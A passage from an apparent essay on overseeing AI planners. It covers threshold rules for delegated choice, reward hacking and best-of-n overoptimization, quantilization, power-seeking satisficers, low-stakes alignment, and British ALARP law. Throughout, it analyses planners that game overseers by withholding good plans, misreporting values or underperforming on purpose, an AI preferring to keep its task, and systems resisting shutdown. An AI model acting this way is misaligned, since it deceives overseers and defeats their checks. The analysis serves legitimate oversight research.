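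| 0.93 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In this example, it is safer to set the threshold too low than too high. Against a fully opposed planner, the overseer loses 0.06 by lowering the threshold from 0.79 to 0.64, but loses 0.30 by raising it by the same amount, to about 0.93. These figures are calculated with a rejection worth nothing. A high threshold does less harm if the overseer can start again or manage comfortably without a plan.

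The threshold of 0.93 comes from the proof, and the best candidate has an even chance of exceeding it. This threshold gives barely more than half of 0.91, so an overseer who knows how plan values are distributed should calculate a threshold for that distribution instead.

*Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to set the threshold that guarantees half. The overseer sets it equal to the total amount by which the plans exceed it, on average. For the ten plans, this threshold is 0.64 and does much better than the one from the proof.

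### When half is the most anyone can secure

For some problems, no threshold gets the company much more than half of what it would average if it could see every plan and choose. Suppose a planner always has a lithium battery programme worth 1 to the company, has a 1% chance of also having a sodium programme worth 100, and proposes lithium whenever the company would accept it. If the company accepts either programme, it always gets lithium, worth 1. If it accepts only sodium, it gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1. If it could see both and choose, it would average 1.99. Kleinberg and Kleinberg use a similar conflict between a safe plan and a rare, very valuable one to show that their guarantee can't be improved in general.

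They also show that a more elaborate exchange with the planner, such as asking for a ranked shortlist or a report on every plan it considered, wouldn't help. A planner that answers in its own interest will steer any such arrangement towards the outcome it likes most, so the overseer would get the same result by announcing which plans the arrangement could produce and letting the planner propose one of them. Asking for several plans can still be useful when a planner is repetitive rather than self-interested.

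The guarantee improves if the planner's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's and no single value has a positive probability. A suitable threshold then guarantees about 63% of what the overseer's own search would yield. If the overseer can also measure how much the planner gains from its proposal, the figure approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. To achieve this, the overseer sets a higher threshold for plans that the planner gains a lot from.

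Kleinberg and Kleinberg extend the result to searches that cost money. Suppose everyone knows the options, but checking whether one is feasible costs money. The overseer then applies the threshold to each option's stopping value. For example, if an option would be worth 80, has a 50% chance of being feasible, and costs 10 to check, its stopping value is 80 − 10 ÷ 0.5 = 60. The overseer still gets at least half of what the best possible search would yield after costs.

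### Plans made of several parts

A research programme usually combines several projects, and a threshold on their total value may let the planner fill the programme with projects it favours. *Optimal Matroid Prophets* includes an example that fits the battery company well. Suppose the company can fund two of three available projects. Two of the three are safe and worth 1 each. The third is risky, with a 25% chance of being worth 12 and otherwise worth nothing. The planner knows in advance whether the risky project will work, and it gains something from every project but more from the safe ones.

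If the only rule is "at most two projects", the planner always chooses both safe ones, and the company gets 2. If the company allows at most one safe project, the planner adds the risky one whenever it will work, because it prefers two projects to one. The company then gets 1 + 12/4 = 4 on average. Choosing with full information would give the company an average of 4.75.

Reserving places in this way, with a threshold for each group of projects, guarantees at least half of the best possible average for a family of requirements called matroids. Matroids include limits on the total number of projects and on the number of each kind.

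Budgets are harder, because one expensive project that the planner likes can use up money that would have paid for two better ones. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) covers all requirements under which dropping a project from an acceptable programme leaves it acceptable. A single threshold on the programme's total value guarantees at least 30% of the best possible average. A more complicated rule guarantees over 41%, although the paper doesn't give the time needed to compute it. No rule can guarantee more than about 48%. The best previous guarantee was 11%.

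These results assume that the projects' values are independent and can be added together. In battery research, one experiment often determines whether another is worth doing, so the guarantees apply better to a set of separate projects than to a single line of research.

### Knowing how hard the planner searched

The right threshold depends on how many candidates the planner considered. Suppose the overseer sets a threshold of 0.79 because it expects the planner to consider ten candidates, but the planner considers only two. In 62% of cases, neither candidate passes, and the overseer averages 0.34 against a fully opposed planner. With a threshold of 0.41, the overseer would have averaged 0.55.

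If the planner has considered a hundred candidates instead, almost every search finds a plan above 0.79, and the planner can propose one that only just passes. The overseer then gets 0.80 on average, whereas a threshold of 0.95 would have given 0.95. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that the overseer needs to know how much effort went into the search more than what the planner gains from its proposal.

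An overseer could try to judge the effort from the quality of past proposals, but the planner may have held back on those. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that deliberate underperformance is hard to recognise from a model's outputs. Holding back is also a problem for Simon's adjustable aspiration level. If the overseer lowers the threshold whenever good plans seem scarce, a planner can lower it by withholding good plans.

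The overseer also has to know roughly what plans are worth. If every plan is worth 40, an overseer with a threshold of 50 rejects them all and gets nothing. The same threshold lets the planner propose a plan worth 50 when others are worth 5,000. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), a guide to research on this problem, notes that with a single planner, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best plan's value without some knowledge of how plan values are distributed.

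Setting a threshold is easier when the work is repeated. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a 2024 study of overseers who learn the distribution over many jobs with the same planner. The study's methods work even with planners that consider how a current proposal will affect later jobs, provided plan values vary smoothly. A company commissioning a single three-year programme has no such record to learn from.

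### When the planner can misstate a plan's value

The thresholds above work only if the overseer can measure a proposal's value. An overseer who relies on the value the planner reports has no real threshold, because the planner can propose the plan it prefers and report a value just high enough to pass. In the ten-plan example, a fully opposed planner would again deliver 0.09.

Carrying out a plan may expose the lie and damage the planner's reputation, so a planner that expects more work has a reason to be honest. Hajiaghayi and Shin point out that this helps less when the job is a one-off or when the true value is expensive to establish. Both conditions are likely in the battery programme.

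An overseer who doesn't trust the reported value can pay to inspect the plan. As in the earlier example with 300 plans, inspecting only the planner's proposal can work far better than searching alone. But when an inspection costs nearly as much as a good plan is worth, accepting a plan without inspecting it can be far better. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show in *Delegation with Costly Inspection* that neither consulting the planner nor choosing alone is always enough.

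If consulting the planner is free, the better of the two still achieves at least a third of what the best possible arrangement could. The proof combines the threshold theorem with a simple bound. Let A be the highest average value of any single plan. Let B be the average value of the best plan after subtracting the cost of inspecting it, counting a plan as zero if it isn't worth that cost. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no arrangement can guarantee more than A + B.

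An overseer who picks the plan with the highest average value, without inspecting it, gets A. An overseer who inspects the planner's proposal and sets a threshold for its value minus the cost of inspection gets at least B/2, for the same reason as before. If M is the larger of these two results, then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so A + B is at most 3M. M is therefore at least a third of what any arrangement could guarantee.

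This guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's, because the comparison is with the best arrangement under the same difficulties. Suppose there are ten plans, each with a 10% chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worthless, and each inspection reduces the overseer's payoff by 95. An overseer who could see every value without that loss would average 65. Here A is 10 and B is about 3, so no arrangement that bears the loss can guarantee more than about 13. With a hundred plans that each have a 1% chance, the overseer who sees everything still averages 63, but the limit under the loss falls to about 4. When inspections reduce the payoff this much, no threshold can get the overseer close to the value of the best plan.

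Consulting the planner may also use resources, such as computing time. If their value is a quarter of B, the known guarantee falls from a third to a quarter of the best arrangement. The guarantee shrinks toward zero as their value rises toward half of B. It is not known whether the overseer can always secure some fixed share for moderately large values beyond that.

### When the planner has another option

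Sometimes the overseer can't measure a proposal's value at all, but knows how the planner is biased. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) gives the example of a firm buying a machine. The operator knows which machine would do the job best but doesn't pay for it, and so tends to favor expensive ones. The firm can't judge the machines, but it can set a price limit.

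This threshold applies to the planner's bias rather than the plan's value. If the machines' values are independent, the best price limit achieves at least a third of what the best list of permitted machines would. Even the best list can be far worse than choosing with full information. Suppose each of ten machines has a 10% chance of being the right one, and the operator likes expensive machines so much that he always buys the most expensive one on the list. That machine is right 10% of the time, although at least one of the ten is right 65% of the time.

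The operator may also have an outside option that the firm can't forbid, such as borrowing a machine from another department. A low price limit rules out the machines that the operator likes for the wrong reasons, but it also makes borrowing more attractive. If the value of borrowing is fixed, the guarantee of a third still holds. If it varies, no fixed share can be guaranteed. The best price limit can then fall short of the best list by a factor that grows in proportion to log ρ ÷ log log ρ, where ρ is the highest possible value divided by the average value under the best list. This factor grows slowly, increasing by only about half when ρ rises from a thousand to a million.

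Thresholds on a plan's value also work less well when the planner has an outside option. Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the planner gains nothing from a rejection, but an AI planner might prefer that no plan goes ahead, for example because it would then keep its current task. Suppose that in the ten-plan example, a plan worth x to the overseer is worth 1 − x to the planner, and having no plan accepted is worth 0.3 to the planner. Any plan that meets the 0.79 threshold is worth at most 0.21 to the planner, so it proposes nothing and the overseer always gets zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the overseer's average to about 0.51. But the overseer can't know that a lower threshold would help unless it knows how much the planner gains when no plan goes ahead.

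## When asking for the best plan makes the outcome worse

A written objective rarely covers everything people want, so a plan can score well by sacrificing something the objective leaves out. In the examples so far, a better score has meant a better plan, since a schedule that takes 9 hours does finish two hours before one that takes 11.

Suppose the battery company collects research programmes from its own engineers and scores each one by how cheap the finished battery should be. Nobody thought to include safety in the score. The proposals fall into four kinds:

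| Programme | Share of proposals | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cheaper supplier | 60% | 60 | 58 |
| Use a thinner casing | 30% | 70 | 66 |
| Develop a new electrolyte | 9.9% | 80 | 74 |
| Leave out the safety vent | 0.1% | 95 | −100 |

Among the programmes that keep the vent, a higher score always goes with a higher true value, so the company could use the score for years without noticing a problem. The trouble starts when it compares enough proposals to come across one without a vent, because that one always wins:

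| Proposals compared | Chance of choosing a programme without a vent | Average measured score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 65.0 | 61.8 |
| 10 | 1% | 76.6 | 69.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 81.4 | 57.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 89.5 | −36.0 |

The measured score rises in every row, so an overseer who watched only the score would see no reason to stop, even though the true value peaks at about 15 proposals. Economists call this kind of effect Goodhart's law, and AI researchers usually call it reward hacking.

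The company could fix the results in this table by adding "keep the vent" to its requirements. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that people can typically repair an objective this way, and that most known cases of reward hacking did little harm. But someone has to notice the omission first, and a more capable planner searches further into plans that nobody has considered. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, even though acting at random would be safe. Under those conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much as stopping at 15 proposals does for the battery company.

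### Choosing the best of many answers

Language models are convenient for testing this because they can produce thousands of answers to the same request. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, an AI model trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer.

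Measuring true quality would normally mean paying people to judge a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected the answer that a small model scored highest out of n, and treated the large model's score for that answer as the true score.

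As n grew, the true score rose and then fell. The gain over an ordinary answer followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the answers the model normally gives, and α and β depend on the small reward model and its training. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If the gain peaked when choosing among 10 answers, choosing among about 740 would be no better than taking the first answer.

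Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The extension is smaller than it sounds, because d increases only from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better true scores. The true score also rose and then fell when the researchers trained the language model to score well instead of picking from its answers.

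The winner's curse alone can't explain the fall in quality, because with independent, normally distributed errors a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models' errors must follow some other pattern, or that the link between score and quality fails in some other way. The missing vent is an example, since the score is wrong by 2 to 6 points for ordinary programmes and by 195 for the one with the highest score.

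How much searching a score can support depends on how much feedback went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true scores of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

K is the permitted value of d², M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the request. The data gives no way to rank answers that appear in no comparison, so the best possible result is the best of those 2pM.

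For best-of-n sampling, K is roughly ln n − 1. With twice as many comparisons, it is therefore worth choosing among roughly twice as many answers, but the extra gain is small. Aouad and colleagues tested from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and that 500-fold increase raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained much smaller models on its choices. For the smallest of these, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, and log M explained 99.0%. The results for larger models favour the square root more clearly. All the results show that returns to extra feedback diminish quickly, which matters more to an overseer than the exact formula.

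*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true score can change as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The paper states a theorem that the score changes direction at most once, so an overseer who saw it start to fall would know that the peak had passed.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true score, which is too broad. Suppose answers are ranked by measured score, and the bottom half have a true value of 0, the next 40% have 1, the next 9.9% have 0 and the top 0.1% have 10. The average true value is 0.41 for a single answer, 0.63 for the top-ranked of three, 0.32 for the top-ranked of 20 and 6.3 for the top-ranked of 1,000, so it changes direction twice as the number of answers grows. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true value changes direction at most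 once as the measured score increases, as in the battery table.

Sampling more answers doesn't always make the outcome worse at practical scales. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) gave school mathematics problems to a small language model and used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers. With the weakest reward model, accuracy was 5.6% lower than for the language model's ordinary answers. With the two strongest, it was 12% and 13% higher. The problems have known correct answers, so these results don't rely on another model's judgment.

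### Drawing at random from the better plans

An overseer who doesn't know where the score is inaccurate can still limit the damage by using quantilization, a method proposed in 2015 by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The method needs a trusted distribution of plans, such as the proposals the battery company's engineers normally make. A quantilizer ranks these plans by measured score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth when q = 0.1.

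MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the idea, describes the main guarantee. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of a plan drawn at random from the trusted distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

To see why, let D(x) be the chance of drawing plan x from the trusted distribution, Q(x) the chance that the quantilizer picks it, and h(x) the harm it would do, which is never negative. The quantilizer never picks a plan below its cut-off. It picks a plan above the cut-off with probability D(x)/q, because it draws from the same plans in the same proportions but from a pool only q times as large. A plan exactly at the cut-off gets at most that probability. So Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every plan. Multiplying by h(x) and adding up over all plans gives

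expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the trusted distribution) ÷ q.

If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.1, the limit is 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01. The overseer doesn't have to know which plans are harmful, or why.

In the battery example, if a programme without a vent counts as a harm of 1, the engineers' proposals have an expected harm of 0.001. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses at random from the top tenth of proposals, which contains all the electrolyte programmes and all the programmes without a vent. It leaves out the vent 1% of the time, exactly at the limit, and its average true value is 72.3. With q = 0.01, it leaves out the vent 10% of the time and averages 56.6, which is worse than taking an engineer's proposal at random. With q = 0.001, it always leaves out the vent.

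Taking the best of ten proposals has the same limit, because ten draws can't make any plan more than ten times as likely. In the example it also leaves out the vent 1% of the time, but its average score is only 69.4, since ten proposals sometimes include no electrolyte programme. Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any method with a given limit on how much likelier each plan can become.

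Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of true value. Let k be the average amount by which the score overstates the value of trusted plans. If the score never understates a plan, then

average true value ≥ average measured score − k/q.

For the battery programmes, k is about 3.2, so the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee is 80.2 − 31.9 = 48.3. This is lower than the guarantee of 61.8 for choosing one of the engineers' proposals at random. A company that knew only k therefore couldn't prove that quantilizing would help, although in this case it raises the average by more than 10 points.

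The guarantee weakens if some plans are better than their scores suggest, because their hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms when the company estimates k. Carey shows that if the hidden benefits have no limit, a quantilizer has a guarantee only when q is 1, which means it imitates the trusted distribution.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed scores. In one, the player should make a hopping robot travel forward, but the score measures how far it leans, so a system that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human players did better than the maximizers in all three games. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the same players with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one with a theoretical guarantee.

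Repeated use weakens the protection too. If the company applied a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each month of a three-year programme, any particular sequence of 36 decisions could become up to 10³⁶ times as likely as in the trusted distribution. A bound that loose gives no protection against harm that builds up over several steps. Applying the quantilizer once, to whole programmes, is safer.

### Where a trusted distribution would come from

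*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten. Picking at random will almost certainly yield a good apple, but searching hard for an extreme one may turn up the rotten one. The essay also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose q. Lowering q can appear to improve the results until they suddenly collapse. In the battery example, the collapse happens between q = 0.1 and q = 0.001.

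The engineers' past proposals are a natural source, but the company would need many of them. If it checked 3,000 proposals and found no harmful ones, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. It would also have to recognise the harmful proposals, including those whose harms appear only years after a programme ends.

For tasks without such a record, the online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human writing. The overseer would ask the model what a good person would do, sample many answers and keep one of the best. The post identifies two weaknesses. The model might imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. The selected answers also become less like anything in the trusted distribution as the overseer samples more answers or asks for more capable people. One of them might imitate a deceptive AI system pretending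 to be a brilliant biologist.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that simply maximize a score, provided the distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. They aren't meant to make language models safer. That seems right, but the conditions limit quantilizers to plans only moderately better than the ones people already make. The commenter thought an unsafe distribution was a bigger danger than the filtering.

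### Aiming for a range

Another approach gives the planner a target to hit instead of a quantity to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes planners that aim for a range on several measures at once. In one of its examples, the planner is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, and it gains nothing by finding an eleventh.

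The algorithm calculates which average results are still possible after each step, then sets a new target for each situation that might follow. Suppose the battery company wants 100 prototypes on average. Building a new laboratory would lead to between 110 and 150, depending on later decisions. The planner pairs this option with a smaller project that would lead to between 60 and 90. If it chooses each with probability one half, then aims for 110 with the laboratory or 90 with the smaller project, the average is 100.

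This leaves the planner free to choose among many steps that fit the target. Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom for safety, for example by preferring steps people normally take, or avoiding situations where a malfunction could disorder the surroundings. They recommend using these preferences to weight a random choice, since maximizing a safety measure could go wrong in the same way as maximizing any other score.

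The algorithm provably meets any achievable target, but only on average. If the battery company asked for an average score of 80, the planner could leave out the vent 57% of the time and look for a cheaper supplier the rest of the time. A programme without a vent scores 95, so requiring every programme to score between 75 and 85 would prevent this, but it would still allow a harmful programme that scored 80. The method also needs a complete model of the environment, and no situation in that environment can ever recur. Dima and colleagues tested only how long part of the algorithm takes to run, so there is no experimental evidence yet that these planners do less harm.

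### Satisficers that build maximizers

An AI system that only has to reach a threshold might do so by building another system that maximizes the score. MIRI raises this objection to satisficing, and replies that quantilizers can avoid it if delegating to a maximizer is rare in the trusted distribution. If one proposal in 10,000 delegates to a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose such a proposal with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The reply gets weaker as it becomes more common for engineers to propose handing work to powerful AI systems. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the systems it builds quantilizers too.

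AI researcher Alex Turner objects more generally that satisficers can share a maximizer's tendency to keep its options open. His argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers many possible objectives. Suppose an AI system can reach four outcomes, one by letting the overseer switch it off and three by staying on. Assign the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 to these outcomes in every possible order. A maximizer stays on in three quarters of the orders, those in which the 10 belongs to an outcome that requires staying on. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 also stays on three quarters of the time, averaged over the orders.

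The argument treats every order as equally likely, whereas developers try to choose objectives under which the system accepts being switched off. Turner's version for quantilizers also starts from a distribution in which every outcome is equally likely, and a distribution of human plans could be very different. If the system resists being switched off in only one in 10,000 trusted plans, the 1/q limit means that a quantilizer chooses such a plan with a probability of at most 1/q times one in 10,000. Turner's result is therefore a strong reason not to rely on a threshold alone, but a weaker reason to avoid quantilizers with a well-chosen distribution.

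### What caution costs

Recent work on language models gives some idea of how much performance an overseer loses by not choosing the highest-scoring answer. Khalaf and colleagues studied a softer version of best-of-n sampling, which picks an answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is zero, the choice is random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Their method, HedgeTune, finds a good value of λ or n using a sample of answers whose true scores are known.

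In one test with 60,000 answers, the score was misleading only for the top 5%. With a well-chosen λ, the average true score was about 10% higher than for ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained reward models, the softer method reached the peak true score and did not fall afterward. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the method worked best when set to ignore it. The overseer still needs some reliable scores to tune the method, and the battery company may not have them for years.

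Huang and colleagues' cautious method weights answers in proportion to how far their scores exceed a cut-off. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much likelier any answer can become, and Huang and colleagues prove that its results don't get worse as the number of samples grows. On the school mathematics problems, it did considerably better than best-of-n with the weakest reward model, gaining 0.9% where best-of-n lost 5.6%. With the strongest, it gained 12.4% and best-of-n gained 13.1%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The comparison is slightly biased towards the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting for each task but always gave best-of-n the full 8,192 answers.

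Another precaution is to use several reward models together. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, and that training several good reward models is expensive.

Quantilizers can also take a lot of computation to run. To draw from the top thousandth of a language model's answers, an overseer needs about a thousand samples for each answer used. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that this can compete with training a larger model for longer. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected answers to avoid repeating the sampling every time. But one reply in a discussion of risk-averse AI systems on Forethought described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

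A cautious company may also look worse than it is. The quantilizer's battery programme usually scores 80, while a rival company that maximizes the same score can announce a 95. Investors who see only the scores will prefer the rival, at least until they can see how its batteries perform in use.

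## Matching the standard to the decision

If the battery company draws at random from the better plans, it misses some good programmes. Whether that is worth it depends on what a bad programme would do. Whether proofs, rival proposals and thresholds are worth using depends on the same thing. An overseer should decide how much to demand of a plan before seeing it, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a standard that the plan already meets.

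The choice of standard depends largely on whether anyone has written down the objective. If the overseer can calculate the objective's value from the plan, the planner can use a bound on the value any plan could achieve to support a claim that its plan is the best. Otherwise, the overseer has to set a threshold for whatever is measurable and compare rival proposals on the rest.

### What a mistake would cost

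An overseer can make two mistakes, accepting a bad plan or missing a better one. Let p be the chance that a plan fails, G what it gains if it works and L what it loses if it fails, both compared with carrying on as before. Accepting the plan is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)G is more than pL, which means that

p < G ÷ (G + L).

Here are three plans with invented but plausible figures:

| Plan | Gain if it works | Loss if it fails | Accept if the chance of failure is below |
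|---|---|---|---|
| A ward's staff schedule for one week | $1,000 | $4,000 | 20% |
| A year of battery research | $3 million | $1 million | 75% |
| Demolishing an old power station | $20 million | $2 billion | 1% |

The company can reasonably fund research that will probably fail. The grid operator should refuse a plan that works 98 times in 100.

L is smaller when a plan can be undone. If a manager can correct a bad staff schedule on Tuesday, the ward loses a day or two of good staffing instead of a week.

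The figures also show where to spend effort. For the power station, finding a plan worth 3% more would gain $600,000, while a check that cut the chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.4% would be worth about $2 million. For the research programme, cutting the chance of failure by a tenth of a percentage point is worth only $4,000, so the company should spend more of its effort looking for better ideas.

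### Low stakes and catastrophes

Averages are a good guide only when no single decision matters much. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about how the system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He calls the other part of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says people don't yet quite know how to define it.

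His formal version uses three quantities. ρ is the most that one decision can change the outcome, k is the number of decisions before the system can learn from any one of them, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an equally capable system that does what people want, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T increases. For the staff schedule, ρ is $5,000, the difference between gaining $1,000 and losing $4,000. If the planner learns from each week before planning the next, k is 1. Leaving out a constant factor, the average shortfall is then at most $1,000 a week over 25 weeks and $250 a week over 400. For the power station, ρ is about $2 billion and T is 1, so the formula doesn't rule out losing everything at stake.

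ρ × k is roughly the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it, so the system's speed matters as much as the size of each possible loss. If an AI system places 1,000 orders a day, each of which could waste $50, and its overseer reviews them weekly, it could waste $350,000 between reviews. The overseer has much more to lose from these orders than from a staff schedule, even though each order looks far more trivial.

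Christiano assumes a perfect objective when he argues that a system can reach this goal. Given such an objective, repeated retraining provably reaches the goal for a simple class of learning problems. He has only an informal argument for neural networks, though he thought the experiments he knew of were consistent with it. He also accepts that nobody can calculate the true value of every decision, since some results take years to appear.

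Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. That world could still deteriorate if people understood none of the steps. Suppose a planner retires 1% of a grid's spare capacity each month. The operator could reverse any one of these cuts, but after several years it may have no spare capacity and no staff who remember how to run the old plant. An overseer who approves each step separately also needs to set a limit on the total change.

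A later reviewer of the post thought existing methods had largely solved the low-stakes problem. The reviewer doesn't cite a particular test, and slow deterioration would be hard to test for because each step looks fine.

### What an overseer can learn from repeated decisions

Repetition helps even when the planner has its own interests. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024) studies an overseer who starts without knowing which plans the planner has. In each round, the overseer announces which plans it would accept, and the planner proposes one or none.

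Suppose the contractor has the same seven jobs every week. The planner can offer schedules of 9, 10 or 11 hours, and again prefers longer ones because they bring its owner more rent. In the first week the contractor accepts any schedule and gets 11 hours. In the second it demands less than 11 and gets 10, and in the third it demands less than 10 and gets 9. In the fourth it demands less than 9 and gets no schedule, so it accepts 9 hours from then on. A contractor who knew that 9 hours was the minimum could skip the fourth week's demand.

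Each proposal rules out at least one plan, so the search ends within K + 1 rounds if the planner has K plans. The overseer finds the planner's best plan, which may not be the best that exists.

A planner that looks ahead can defeat the method. If it proposes nothing in the second week, the contractor will conclude that 11 hours is the best the planner can do, and the planner gives up one week's rent for higher rent in every later week. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if the planner gives as much weight to every future round as to the present one, no method can guarantee that the overseer's average loss shrinks towards zero.

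If the planner cares less about the future, the overseer can respond by reacting slowly. Suppose the planner values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, and gains between 0 and 1 from each accepted plan. The overseer ignores what happened in the most recent D rounds when setting the threshold, where

D = T_γ × ln(T_γ ÷ ε), rounded up, and T_γ = 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

With this delay, the planner can't profit from giving up more than ε now to influence later thresholds. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, D is 47 rounds. By then, everything the planner could ever gain is worth at most 0.07 to it today, so it won't hide a plan that would earn it more than 0.1.

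This protection is slow. Each change of threshold would take 47 weeks, so the contractor would need nearly three years to try the three changes. If γ were 0.99, each change would take about 13 years. The overseer also has to know roughly how patient the planner is and the least it gains from having a plan accepted, and people may not know either of these things about an AI system.

The simple method works without a delay if a different planner with the same plans arrives each week, because no planner gains from later rounds. An overseer might imitate this by starting a new copy of an AI system each week that has no memory of earlier copies. That would help only if each copy didn't care what later copies could get.

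When the plans' values vary from week to week, the overseer has to compare average results. The paper's method picks a few evenly spaced thresholds and favours those that have done well or that the overseer has rarely tried. With 10,000 rounds it uses about six. If the planner doesn't think ahead, the loss per round, leaving out a constant factor, is around 3% of the most a plan can be worth with 10,000 rounds and around 21% with 100.

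### When British law lets a risk remain

Long before AI systems proposed plans, institutions had to decide how much proof to demand. British safety law generally requires employers to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. An owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

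The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly justified. Between these extremes, the employer must adopt the measure unless it can show why it shouldn't. A measure can therefore cost more than its benefits are worth and still be compulsory.

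In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reduces the test to what more an operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. The operator has to address only improvements that somebody can name, not every possible plant design. A withdrawn HSE note, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, said explicitly that a risk counted as ALARP if neither the inspectors nor the operator could identify another measure that looked reasonable.

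The employer usually doesn't have to go through this argument, because it can follow recognised good practice. ONR adds that "good" doesn't mean "best", and that the law doesn't require the highest standard anyone has achieved. But whether an operator can afford a measure doesn't count, so a struggling company can't argue for a lower standard.

The withdrawn note also gave rough numbers for "gross". Inspectors divided the cost of preventing one death by the value the government placed on preventing it, then about £1 million. Near the level of risk HSE considered broadly acceptable, a measure could be grossly disproportionate at a ratio of 1 or 2. Near the level it considered unacceptable, the ratio had to be at least 10 for the measure to be grossly disproportionate. A measure that cost £5 million for each death prevented might be optional at a fairly safe site and compulsory at a dangerous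 one.

Some people think the test demands too much. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, quotes a court judgment that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed asking what is proportionate instead. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry. It also complained that ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit, noting that the average person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources. An overseer who copies the test should therefore fix the ratio in advance and raise it only where the possible harm is large.

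### How brokers show that they looked

When a broker buys shares for a customer, the decision is small, frequent and easy to compare with alternatives. A rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reflects this. *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires the broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the price is as favourable as possible under the conditions at the time. FINRA looks at how the broker searched, including the number of markets it checked, and doesn't require proof that no better price existed anywhere.

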